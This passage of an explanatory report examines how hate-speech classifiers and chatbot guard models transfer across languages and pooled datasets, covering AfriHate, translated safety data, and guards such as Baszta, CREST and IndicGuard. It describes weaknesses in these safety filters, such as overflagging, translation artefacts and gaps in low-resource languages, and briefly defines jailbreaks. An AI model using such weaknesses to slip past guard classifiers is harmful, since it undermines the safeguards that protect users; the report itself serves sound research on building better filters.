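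The clearest gains came in classes with few local examples. isiZulu had at most 47 hateful tweets for training and validation, and joint training raised its F1 on the hate class from 69 to 80. Its close relative isiXhosa was also in the pool and may account for much of that gain, but the researchers did not train on smaller groups of languages to test this. In Twi, the rare class is neutral, and its F1 rose from 22 to 40 while F1 on hate fell by one point. In Yorùbá, F1 on hate remained low, rising only from 7 to 12.

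The Hausa classifier already scored 80 on hate when trained on Hausa alone, and joint training lowered the score to 73. Words like *aboki* could be the reason, since the pool includes languages from southern Nigeria, but nobody checked.

GPT-4o beat the joint classifier in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá but lost to it in the other twelve languages, by 24 points in isiXhosa. In Yorùbá it scored 53 on the hate class, far above either fine-tuned classifier. A few local examples also helped. Averaged over all languages and five wordings of the prompt, GPT-4o scored 63 with no examples, 69 with five and 72 with twenty. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, rose from 22 with no examples to 53 with five. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

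### Why this pool did less damage

Joint training on AfriHate never caused losses close to the 16 points seen for Persian and Malay in the fourteen-language pool. A likely reason is AfriHate's shared labelling scheme. An insult that targets no group is labelled abusive in every AfriHate language, whereas in the other pool's Urdu data it was labelled hate. The shared scheme should remove much of the model shift, but not all of it, since Somali and Tigrinya annotators often disagreed among themselves. Covariate shift also remains, because hate is mostly about politics in the Tigrinya tweets and mostly about ethnicity in the Swahili tweets.

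A language can evidently benefit from pooling even when it makes up a small share of the data. Algerian Arabic accounted for about 1% of the training tweets, less than Persian's 2% of the other pool, but it gained more than any other language.

But the two studies differ in much more than their labelling rules. AfriHate comes almost entirely from one platform, its classifiers sort posts into three classes instead of two, and it uses a different type of base model. Algerian Arabic also had only 716 labels of its own, compared with 2,060 for Persian, and under the break-even formula a target with fewer labels can benefit from a more distant source. A cleaner test would keep the tweets fixed and change only the labelling rules between languages.

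### Borrowing text without the labels

A team can also borrow unlabelled text. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining AfroXLMR, a close relative of the model above, on 3.56 million sentences in fourteen African languages, about half from X and half from news. They then fine-tuned the original and the adapted model on AfriHate. The added text has no labels, so it can't bring in another community's rules about what counts as hate. But the languages still share one model and could compete for its capacity.

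Average macro-F1 over fourteen of the AfriHate languages rose from 65.2 to 69.8. More than a third of that gain came from Yorùbá, which rose from 53 to 78. The 78 is hard to trust, because Yorùbá fell back to 55 when the researchers added another round of pretraining on text from an emotion dataset. Without Yorùbá, the average gain was 3.1 points. isiXhosa gained 8.3, Oromo 6.9 and Tigrinya 5.7. Hausa and Swahili, the two languages that had lost from joint training over five runs, fell slightly again.

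The amount of text in a language did not predict how much that language gained. Hausa had 672,000 sentences in the corpus and lost 0.8 points, while Oromo had 93,000 and gained 6.9. Algerian Arabic had none and still gained 2.6, perhaps from the Moroccan sentences or from the general style of social media.

Some of these gains started from weak baselines. The unadapted model scored 51 on isiXhosa and 50 on Tigrinya, where the own-language classifiers in *AFRIHATE* reached 79 and 72. After adaptation, Belay and colleagues' model still scored more than 15 points below those classifiers in both languages. The difference between the two base models is unlikely to explain the gap, because the unadapted AfroXLMR also did well on both languages in the earlier tests. But in Amharic and Oromo, the adapted model beat both the own-language classifiers and the joint classifier from *AFRIHATE* by 3 to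 5 points.

Specialising in African languages does not guarantee a better model either. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) found that general multilingual models outperformed Africa-specialised ones on a related task, detecting polarising posts in African languages.

### How many target labels make borrowing unnecessary?

AfriHate trained its own-language and joint classifiers on the full training sets, so comparing them can't show how the value of borrowing from other languages changes as a language gains labels. Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) had already measured this directly in *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, using datasets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian and treating each language as if labels were scarce. They drew random training samples of twelve sizes, from 10 posts to 2,000, and repeated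 each size with ten random seeds.

On every sample, the researchers fine-tuned a model built for the sample's language and XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained on tweets. They also trained further copies of XLM-T on 20,000 English posts from one of three datasets before fine-tuning them on the target posts. They had chosen datasets with similar definitions of hate, which limits model shift. The table shows macro-F1 on held-out posts from the same target datasets, averaged over the five languages and, in the last column, also over the three English datasets.

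| Target labels | Model for that language | XLM-T | XLM-T, English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 44 | 60 |
| 200 | 67 | 65 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 72 | 72 |

With 20 target labels, the English data improved results by 16 points. With 200 labels the gain was less than 3 points, mostly because of Hindi. With 2,000 there was no gain, and the models built for a single language were slightly ahead.

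Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. Each doubling added about 5.5 points for the Spanish model and about 2.5 for XLM-T with the English dataset that worked best for Spanish. Going from 10 labels to 20 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, at a hundredth of the annotation cost.

The English data did little harm even when it no longer helped. With 2,000 target-language labels, it lowered XLM-T's score by at most about 2 points in any language. The order of training may be one reason. The model trained on the target posts last, rather than on a strict pool of both languages, so the 20,000 English posts could not outweigh them.

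These results are all for new posts from the same collection as the training data. Röttger and colleagues also tested on Multilingual HateCheck, a suite of about 3,000 test cases per language that covers many kinds of hate and many harmless sentences that resemble it. On this suite, English data kept helping until the model had far more labels in the target language. With 2,000 Italian labels, XLM-T scored 51 without English data and 75 when it was first trained on the best of the English datasets. In Spanish the scores were 63 and 80.

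Adding target-language labels could even make the classifiers worse on this test. When XLM-T was first trained on the same English data, its score fell from 60 to 31 in Arabic and from 57 to 33 in Hindi as the number of target-language labels rose from 20 to 2,000, because it increasingly classified everything as harmless. The researchers attribute this to how narrowly the tweets were collected. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about hatred between Islamic sects.

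Only one of the three English datasets gave a large and lasting benefit. Its annotators had written entries specifically to fool classifiers. The HateCheck cases are also designed to expose weaknesses, so some of the advantage may come from a similar style. With 2,000 Spanish labels and either of the other two English datasets, XLM-T scored 61 or 64, about the same as without any English data.

About 200 local labels can replace 20,000 English ones if future posts resemble the labelled sample, but even 2,000 local labels may be too few if the posts differ from it.

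### Swear words that mislead a borrowed classifier

A few local labels help so much partly because some very common phrases don't mean what their individual words suggest. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on English, Italian and Spanish tweets about immigrants and women, then tested each on the other languages. Transfer into Italian and Spanish worked fairly well for hate against immigrants but failed badly for hate against women. On Italian tweets about women, a classifier trained on Italian scored 81, while one trained on English scored 45 and one trained on Spanish scored 34.

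Much of the failure came from taboo interjections. *Porca puttana* contains a slur against women, but Italians shout it at a broken washing machine much as English speakers would shout "damn it". English speakers have no equivalent habit, so a classifier trained on other languages labels the phrase as misogyny. Of the 294 tweets in the Italian test set that contained *porca puttana* or a similar phrase, the Italian-trained classifier labelled 291 correctly, and the one trained on other languages only 9. This is covariate shift, as in the example of the farmers' snakes.

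These phrases made up 29% of the Italian test set, partly because the dataset's creators searched for tweets by keyword. On an ordinary feed they would be rarer and would lower the overall score less, but the classifier would still wrongly flag people who were only swearing.

Adding very few local labels recovered much of the lost performance. Nozza added a random 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data, which raised the score on Italian from 44 to 66. Adding about 29 Spanish tweets to the English and Italian data raised the score on Spanish from 60 to 70.

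She also combined the full training sets of two languages at a time. Adding either of the other languages raised the Spanish score by 3 to 4 points and barely changed the Italian score, but the English score fell 11 points when she added Spanish and 9 when she added Italian. The English losses are less certain because the model trained on English alone scored only 56.

Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (*Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, 2022) reran the transfer tests with equal amounts of data in each language, new random splits and five runs per classifier. The English-trained classifier still scored 43 on Italian tweets about women, compared with 88 for the Italian-trained one. They also found failures that the unequal datasets had hidden. English-to-Spanish transfer for hate against immigrants now scored 49, compared with 81 with Spanish training data. On HateCheck, transfer lowered scores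 most on test cases with slurs, by about 15 points for immigrants and 17 for women.

Replacing a general multilingual model with XLM-T, which had been trained on 200 million tweets in over 30 languages, helped somewhat. For tweets about women, the average gap between training on local data and training on borrowed data narrowed from 26 points to 22. This fits the idea behind AfroXLMR-Social that a model can learn something about how people talk from unlabelled posts. Montariol and colleagues also tried adding training on other labelled tasks in both languages at once. Adding sentiment analysis and name-finding together improved transfer by 2.5 points for tweets about immigrants but worsened it by 4.7 for tweets about women.

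Nozza concluded that transfer without any target labels was not feasible. That now looks too strong as a general rule, since *When Does Hate Transfer?* found languages where a single well-matched source did as well as local data. However, identifying that source requires labelled posts in the target language.

A classifier may need more local labels than the figure of 200 suggests. In the five target datasets that Röttger and colleagues used, between 12% and 42% of posts were hateful, so a sample of 200 contained roughly 25 to 84 hateful posts. On a feed where 1% of posts are hateful, 200 random posts would contain about two. AfriHate had 3,336 Yorùbá training tweets, but so few were hateful that the classifier trained on them scored 7 on hate. The 200 labels also don't include those needed to check the result. Röttger and colleagues set aside another 500 labelled posts per language for development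 and 2,000 for testing, except in Arabic, where the dataset was too small.

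## Pooling datasets that define harm differently

AfriHate's annotators all worked from the same definitions, but teams that pool existing datasets seldom have shared definitions, even within one language. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) trained classifiers on three English datasets, each labelled by raters who were asked a different question. Classifiers trained on the largest dataset mostly failed on the other two, and training on all three brought no clear improvement.

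| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters' countries | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Offensiveness of online comments | 21 countries | 620 | 194 |
| CREHate | Toxicity of posts | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US | 222 | 70 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | India, US | 114 | 36 |

The researchers mainly wanted to know how ratings vary between cultures. They sorted raters' countries into four groups using the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. For each item, they estimated the probability that a majority of each group would call it unsafe.

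Between 11% and 13% of the items in each dataset were probably unsafe according to exactly one group. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a D3 comment that criticised the Catholic Church for being slow to learn, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. A dataset's labels therefore depend partly on which raters its creators hired. However, the share of items that only one group considers unsafe falls to about 3% in D3 and CREHate and 7% in DICES-990 if the probability has to exceed 70% instead of 50%. These groupings also explain little of the disagreement between raters. Adding culture to age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, and in those six it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by about 6% on average.

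For the transfer test, Saakyan and colleagues used only items that all groups agreed were safe or all agreed were unsafe, with equal numbers of each. They fine-tuned two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, which is roughly ten times larger, with ten random seeds each. A classifier that flags everything would score an F1 of 67 on the unsafe class. After training on D3, neither model reliably beat that score on CREHate, and only Gemma beat it on DICES-990.

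The different questions may explain this failure, since a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without offending anyone. But chatbot conversations are also a different kind of text from online comments, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Cultural disagreement can't explain the failure, because all the groups agreed about these items. The test sets are also so small that a modest benefit from pooling could easily have gone unnoticed. With 36 conversations, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

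### One post, three labels

Differences in text and differences in rules are easier to separate with a single post. Take "The fucking bus is late again", which swears but attacks nobody. Three published definitions give it three labels:

- **Vulgar.** Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish guard model with a category for profanity, whether or not it has a target.
- **Normal.** In 2022, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, reserved "offensive" for tweets that insult, taunt, humiliate or discriminate against a person or group.
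- **Hate.** The annotators of the Urdu dataset in the fourteen-language pool counted profanity as hate.

Suppose a team pools data labelled under all three definitions and treats everything except "normal" as harmful. Source $k$ contributes $n_k$ posts of this kind, with the label $y_k = 1$ for harmful or $0$ for harmless. If the model can't tell which source a post came from, it has to give them all the same probability $p$ of being harmful. The usual training loss is

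$$-\sum_k n_k\left[y_k \log p + (1-y_k)\log(1-p)\right],$$

and it is lowest at

$$p = \frac{\sum_k n_k y_k}{\sum_k n_k},$$

the average of the labels. With equal numbers from each source, the model learns a probability of 0.67 and flags the post. If the target follows the second definition, that is a mistake, even though every target label in the pool was correct.

Balancing the pool doesn't help here, because the classifier follows the target's label only if target posts make up more than half of the examples of this kind. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would clear the post, but it would also clear any post that the target and only one of the other two sources label harmful.

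When a pool contains several languages, the model can use a text's language to decide which definition of harm applies, but it can't do this with two English datasets from the same platform. The team could mark each text with its source, but a model that learns entirely separate definitions gets less help from the borrowed labels. Saakyan and colleagues tried a version of this with cultural groups, training models on all three datasets with a separate output for each group. On D3, the models did not consistently beat a classifier that flags everything.

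### Relabelling nine datasets under one scheme

Another option is to discard the old labels. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this to build GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. The sources range from 632 to 9,219 items and include chatbot conversations, user prompts and AI agent logs. Some had only safe and unsafe labels, while others had different names for similar violations.

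The researchers first matched the datasets' categories. For example, they merged one dataset's "violence and physical harm" with another's category for violence and abetting it. This left 19 categories, which they cut to 15 by merging ones that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. They didn't translate each old label into the new scheme because they judged that this would introduce mismatches and noise.

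Instead, they had three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) relabel every item. Each model decided whether an item was safe and, if not, which categories it violated. The researchers accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both safety and categories, as they did for 20,133 items (62%). Human annotators decided the other 12,327, using the category definitions and typical examples from the original datasets. The models may have agreed more often about safety alone, since disagreement over a single category sent an item to human annotators.

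A single model could learn the new labels well. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned guard models on seven of the nine sources and tested them on unseen items from the same seven. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guard model, reached an F1 of 91.3 on the unsafe class. The researchers argue that one model has difficulty maintaining the boundaries of so many kinds of harm, so they built a system that routes each conversation to specialised models. That system scored 91.5 and was also only slightly better at naming the right categories, at 71.0 against 70.5. Conflict between kinds of harm therefore seems to lower a single model's performance only slightly once the labels are consistent. However, these scores all use the new labels, so they don't measure how much the relabelling itself helped.

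Relabelling did not make the sources interchangeable. On the two sources held out of training, F1 on the unsafe class fell to 37 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 66 for the routed system. Part of the fall is due to unsafe items being rarer there, which lowers F1 by itself. The published scores imply that they made up between 15% and 24% of items, compared with about 60% in the first test. But Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell steeply, which suggests that the texts themselves still differed between sources (covariate shift) after the labelling rules had been unified.

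Language models used as annotators may also mislabel items for communities that see harm differently. When Saakyan and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash to predict how the four cultural groups would rate items, its predictions did not reliably beat the flag-everything baseline on D3. Three models may give an item the same label only because they share a bias. A team serving a low-resource language would therefore need local people to check the items that the models label the same way, as well as those they label differently.

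### A Polish classifier that kept its sources' labels

Górski and colleagues, at the Polish company Billennium, reused existing labels and did no annotation of their own. They trained Baszta on 26,248 Polish texts, including cyberbullying data, profane posts from a social site, chatbot prompts, translated self-harm posts and 1,294 synthetic prompts. The pool also contains the 6,885 texts used to train Sójka, an existing Polish guard model. Volunteers had labelled those texts in five categories: hate, vulgar, sex, crime and self-harm. The Billennium team mapped every other publisher's labels onto the same five.

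Many of the sources had labels only for hate, so a text from one of them could be full of profanity but have no vulgarity label. A model trained to treat the missing label as a "no" would learn that such text is not vulgar.

The team compared Baszta with a similarly sized version of Sójka on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 prompts, almost all of them harmful. The scores are F1 for each category.

| Category | Prompts in category | Baszta | Sójka |
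|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 505 | 96.5 | 58.7 |
| Hate | 43 | 57.5 | 4.5 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Sex | 18 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
| Vulgar | 4 | 57.1 | 88.9 |

Baszta's gains here are less impressive than they look, because its developers chose its thresholds using these same prompts and left Sójka at its default. A classifier that flagged every prompt as crime would score 98.5 in the crime category, higher than Baszta. Sójka still leads on sex and vulgarity despite this disadvantage, but those leads are based on only 18 and 4 prompts. When the team tuned both models on one part of the set and tested them on the rest, Sójka's macro-F1 was 78 and Baszta's was 71, a difference that could be due to chance.

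Four other Polish test sets are more informative because they contain harmless text. The team set both models' thresholds for these test sets using the same separate data.

| Test set | What counts as harmful | F1, Baszta | F1, Sójka | Harmless items flagged, Baszta | Harmless items flagged, Sójka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | Cyberbullying | 67 | 44 | 10% | 9% |
| PolyGuard-PL | Harmful prompts | 56 | 48 | 36% | 20% |
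| HateCheck-PL | Hate, in purpose-written test cases | 64 | 77 | 33% | 66% |
| BAN-PL | Posts that moderators removed | 67 | 75 | 86% | 23% |

BAN-PL labels a post harmful if the moderators of Wykop.pl, a Polish social site, took it down. Posts that they left up count as harmless, even if they are full of swearing and insults, and Baszta flagged 86% of those. With the same thresholds, it flagged only 5.5% of the safe texts in its own validation data, so the thresholds were not too low in general. Górski and colleagues conclude that Baszta learned to detect harmful language, while scoring well on BAN-PL requires predicting what a moderator would remove.

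That explanation is incomplete, because Sójka uses the same five written definitions and flagged only 23%. Training on labels from the additional sources may have made Baszta stricter than the volunteers were. But Baszta also has a different base model and training objective, and the team did not train a model with that same base and objective on Sójka's corpus alone, so it is unclear whether the extra sources caused negative transfer.

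Pooling also let test data into the training data, which included 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, a Polish safety test set. Baszta scored an F1 of 99.7 at detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, but the team discarded the result after finding the overlap.

### Closer text with the wrong labels

Researchers had earlier concentrated on differences in text. In 2022, Toraman and colleagues tested what happens when the topic changes but the labelling rule stays the same. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, split equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sport, and had annotators label them all under one set of guidelines. They then trained a model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others.

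On average, these models reached 96% of the score of a model trained on the test topic in English, and 92% in Turkish. Sport was the worst source, at 94% and 88%. The English figures are somewhat inflated because about two thirds of the tweets are normal, so labelling every tweet normal would already reach 63%. Even so, changing the topic lowered scores far less than one might expect from the failures between D3 and the other datasets. Toraman and colleagues also had 18,000 training tweets per topic, all from one platform, so the shared rule can't fully explain the small drop. They did not test whether pooling several topics beats training on the target topic alone.

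A classifier can still learn to associate a topic's words with hate. One widely used English dataset contains many sexist tweets about women in sports broadcasting, so a classifier trained on it may treat "football" as a sign of hate. In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) tried to remove such associations automatically.

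They first trained a simple word-based model to tell source posts from unlabelled target posts, which gave them a list of words typical of the source. While training the hate-speech classifier, they measured after each pass through the data how much every word contributed to its decisions. Words that were both typical of the source and influential formed a set $W$, and in the next pass the classifier minimised

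$$L + \lambda \sum_{t \in W} \phi(t)^2,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $\phi(t)$ is the contribution of word $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier could still rely on "football", but only at a cost.

Across six pairings of three English datasets, the average macro-F1 rose from 58.1 to 60.5, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 5.3 points. The method needs labelled target posts only for choosing settings, but it wasn't compared with a classifier trained on target labels, so the results don't show whether borrowing data was worthwhile.

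Bose and colleagues penalise source-specific words and keep every source post in training. Source screening decides whether to use a dataset or how much weight to give it, though some screening methods instead penalise the distance between source and target parameters. The word penalty leaves wrong labels in place. If source annotators flag all swearing and the target forum allows it, the penalty won't apply to a swear word that is equally common in both, because that word won't be on the list of source-specific words.

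Choosing source posts that resemble the target has the same limitation. In the ideal version, a team knows how often each kind of text $x$ occurs in the source, $p_S(x)$, and in the target, $p_T(x)$, and weights every source post by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. The expected loss of a classifier $f$ on the weighted data is

$$\sum_x p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y_S(x)) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(f(x), y_S(x)),$$

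where $\ell$ is the loss on one post and $y_S(x)$ is the label that the source's rule gives it. The weights remove the covariate shift completely, but the labels are still the source's. If 10% of the target forum's posts contain swearing that the forum allows and the source forbids, a classifier that learns the source's rule perfectly will be wrong about 10% of posts, however much data it has. Matching the text can even make the conflict worse. If only 2% of the original source posts contained such swearing, the weighting gives them five times as much influence.

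Baszta's synthetic training prompts imitate the commanding style of Gadzi Język. Removing them from the training data of a closely related version of the model lowered macro-F1 on that test from 63 to 47, so the model needed text in that style. Similar text wasn't enough for BAN-PL, because the training pool included profane posts from that dataset and Baszta still flagged most of what the site's moderators had allowed.

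A team can find a conflict between rules only by comparing labels on the same text. People who know the target's policy can relabel a random sample of source posts and count how many labels change. If 20 of 200 change, the rate across the whole source dataset is probably between 7% and 15%. Some of those changes will be ordinary inconsistency between annotators. Even under Toraman and colleagues' shared guidelines, all five annotators agreed on only 38% of tweets. A second person should therefore relabel the same sample under the target's policy, to measure how often two people disagree under the same rule.

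If nearly all the changed posts are untargeted swearing, the team can relabel the untargeted swearing in that source and keep the rest. Separate categories for vulgarity and hate make this easier. On HateCheck-PL's profane but non-hateful test cases, at least one of Baszta's five categories flagged 96%, but its hate category flagged only 7%. A forum that tolerates swearing could ignore the vulgar category and still use the one for hate.

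## Chatbot safety filters trained on translated data

A team can avoid conflicting labelling rules by translating one labelled dataset instead of merging several. Developers of guard models usually start with English data. They machine-translate each prompt or chatbot answer, give the translation the original's label, and train one classifier on all the versions. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, is harmful in any language, so its label still applies after translation. A set of 30,000 English items becomes 390,000 items in 13 languages for little more than the price of the translation.

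The Tamil and Hindi versions of a translated prompt contain the same request, so adding Tamil to a Hindi training set exposes the model to new wording but not to new kinds of harm. A language that already has its own translated copy of the prompts therefore has less to gain from the rest of the pool than Algerian Arabic had in AfriHate, where each language had its own tweets.

Translated data also reflects the situations that English-speaking users and annotators thought of. Three guard models draw on the same English dataset, Aegis 2.0, which contains about 30,000 human-labelled items from conversations with chatbots. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) translated its prompts directly. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, adapted the dataset and translated it into eight languages. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) then translated parts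 of NVIDIA's dataset into ten South Asian languages.

### What goes wrong in translation

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by the American company Astroware, gives the fullest account of translation failures. Its developers used language models to write English prompts from a detailed safety policy and other models to translate them, for a total of 46 languages. Some translation models refused to handle harmful prompts, and a filter that looked for English phrases missed one refusal written in Swahili. Repetitive loops affected over 27% of one model's Yorùbá output.

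The developers also used a language model to check that each harmful prompt was still harmful after translation. In a trial on Amharic, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yorùbá, so the languages that frontier models handle worst got the least checking.

Even accurate translations can mislead a classifier if developers choose the wrong prompts to translate. In the training data for an early version of the HaloGuard classifier, all the prompts in languages other than English were harmful. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed the data by translating a harmless counterpart along with each harmful prompt. When they added translations without limiting their number,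 harmless translated prompts grew to about two thirds of the pool, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

Joshi and colleagues tried to adapt the content to each target culture before translating it. One language model picked out the items tied to a particular culture, and a second rewrote them in English for the target culture. Google Translate was then used for the translation. For India, a request for another joke about Jews became one about Sardars, or Sikhs. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, and some were unchanged or had only superficial edits.

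Four language models then labelled each adapted item again, and the team kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label. A later filter translated items back into English and discarded any whose label had changed. These checks remove many errors, but they also remove examples that reflect real cultural differences. If an insult is harmless in English but dangerous in Hindi, the pipeline is likely to discard it, although a Hindi classifier needs such examples.

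A label kept from a source dataset can fit poorly in a new setting. The only sample that Bramhecha and colleagues print from their cultural data is a request in Marathi for help with an essay supporting the British Raj, labeled as identity hate. The team kept the source dataset's labels unchanged, so this label is not based on Marathi speakers' judgments of the request.

### CREST: thirteen languages for a hundred

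CREST is a small classifier that covers 100 languages after training on 13. Bansal and Mishra chose the 13 by grouping languages according to how an existing model represents them:

1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
2. They ran every sentence through XLM-R, an open model pretrained on unlabelled text in those languages, and averaged the resulting vectors within each language.
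3. They used a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort the 100 average vectors into eight groups.
4. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, translated the Aegis prompts into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13 versions together.

This method needs no labelled posts to screen languages, whereas the hate-speech clusters in the fourteen-language study came from a matrix of transfer scores. Some of the groups look sensible. Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Sinhala are grouped together, as are Swahili, Hausa and Somali. Others are strange. Malay is grouped with Chinese and Japanese, while its close relative Indonesian is grouped with Filipino and Esperanto. It is also unclear why the researchers chose eight groups. They say that eight maximised inertia, the total squared distance between languages and the centres of their groups, but inertia is always highest with a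 single group.

The larger version of CREST, with 560 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3 on six English safety tests. On machine translations of those tests into eleven low-resource languages that it had not been trained on, its average for each language ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese). Taken at face value, these scores mean that a classifier can cover languages like Hausa and Pashto with almost no loss in F1 and no training data in those languages.

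But four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts. The classifier can't raise a false alarm on them, so its precision is always 1, and if $r$ is the share of harmful prompts it catches, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A classifier that flags everything scores 100 on a test that contains only harmful requests. CREST scored 88 on one such test in Thai, compared with 83 in English. On JBB-Behaviors, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it scored 69 in Thai and 78 in English. Flagging everything on that test would score 67. These results suggest that CREST flags too many harmless requests in Thai, and averaging the scores from the six tests largely hides this.

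The same problem affects the comparison of transfer within and between language groups. Bansal and Mishra trained one model on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both, then tested each model on six languages from Hindi's group and six from Chinese's. The averages below, calculated from their published scores, are listed separately for the tests with only harmful prompts and the two that also contain harmless ones.

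| Tested on | Trained on | Four harmful-only tests | Two mixed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Indic languages | Hindi | 91.0 | 76.8 |
| Six Indic languages | Chinese | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| Six Indic languages | Hindi and Chinese | 93.8 | 75.3 |
| Six East and Southeast Asian languages | Chinese | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Six East and Southeast Asian languages | Hindi | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| Six East and Southeast Asian languages | Hindi and Chinese | 92.5 | 77.0 |

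A source from the same group worked better than one from the other group, as the clustering predicts, but the advantage was only about a point on the mixed tests. The model trained on both languages had the highest average over all six tests in both groups, and the researchers conclude that the two sources complement each other. But on the mixed tests, that model scored lowest in both groups. Pooling seems to have made the classifier more likely to flag items as harmful, which raises scores on tests where every item is harmful but lowers them on tests that include harmless items.

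CREST reports results for models trained only on the target language for just two languages, Assamese and Sindhi. On Assamese, the model trained on Assamese alone scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi alone scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the Sindhi model scored 85.6 and the Hindi model scored 86.1. So translated Hindi data can replace translated Assamese or Sindhi data with a loss of less than a point. But the test didn't combine Hindi data with data in the target language, and CREST didn't compare its 13-language model with a model trained only on the target language. It also didn't test 13 randomly chosen languages, so the grouping may have contributed nothing.

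The Indic tests show that training data in one language can work well for that language but poorly for other Indic languages. The Sindhi-trained model averaged only 78.0 across fifteen Indic languages, compared with 85.6 for the Hindi-trained model and 84.8 for the Kannada-trained model.

### One language against all of them

IndicGuard compares training on one language with training on several together, which CREST does not. Bramhecha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B separately on English and on each of ten South Asian languages, then fine-tuned the same model on all eleven together, with about 25,000 training items per language. The models classify both users' prompts and chatbots' responses. The scores below are F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by class size, for models trained on every type of data the team had.

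| Language | Prompts, own language | Prompts, all eleven | Change | Responses, own language | Responses, all eleven | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 85.1 | 84.9 | −0.2 | 82.1 | 86.1 | +4.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.5 | 84.2 | −0.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | +2.0 |
| Punjabi | 84.2 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 | +1.9 |
| Tamil | 83.6 | 84.6 | +1.0 | 82.7 | 84.2 | +1.5 |
| Bengali | 84.5 | 85.1 | +0.6 | 84.1 | 85.3 | +1.2 |
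| Urdu | 83.6 | 84.3 | +0.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 | +1.2 |
| Malayalam | 84.2 | 85.5 | +1.3 | 82.8 | 83.8 | +1.0 |
| Telugu | 84.5 | 85.1 | +0.6 | 82.8 | 83.7 | +0.9 |
| Hindi | 84.2 | 84.2 | 0.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 | −1.5 |
| English | 86.4 | 86.1 | −0.3 | 84.9 | 82.0 | −2.9 |
| Kannada | 84.1 | 82.6 | −1.5 | 82.1 | 78.2 | −3.9 |

Over the ten South Asian languages, training on all the data improved the average by 0.2 points on prompts and 0.8 on responses. These gains are very small for eleven times the data, as expected if the extra items are translations of ones the model has already seen. With about 2,000 test items per language, changes of less than about 2 points may be chance, so the clearest effects are a gain for Marathi and a loss for Kannada. Kannada's score fell even though the pool includes three languages from the same family, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, whose scores all rose.

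Some of the comparison may be unsound. The shared model's scores on English responses look like those of a classifier that gives nearly every response the same label, on a test where about 87% of responses have that label. The English-only model's scores don't have this pattern, so the two models' scores may come from different test sets. The shared model also averages 84.6 on prompts, well below the 88.0 the team reports elsewhere for what appears to be the same model.

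The study's main ablation was meant to separate the value of generic, culturally adapted and jailbreak data, but doesn't. (Jailbreaks are prompts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.) The published averages for prompts are the finished model's scores on three different mixtures of test items: 86.7 for generic data, 86.5 with cultural data added and 88.0 with jailbreaks as well. The last is highest because jailbreaks were the easiest items to detect, at 92.3, while cultural items were the hardest, at 85.2.

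The team trained three multilingual models on growing amounts of data, and their average scores on prompts fell from 85.8 with generic data alone to 85.4 and then 84.6. Both additions made the guard slightly worse if the test items stayed the same, but the scores can't be compared if the tests grew along with the training data.

### What translation does for English and for everyone else

Training a guard on translated data gives a large gain over training it only on English. NVIDIA's English-only guard averaged an F1 of 64.2 on the harmful class across nine languages and eight test sets, while a guard built on the same base model but trained on plain translations averaged 81.7. In Arabic, the score on one set of toxic prompts rose from 25 to 86.

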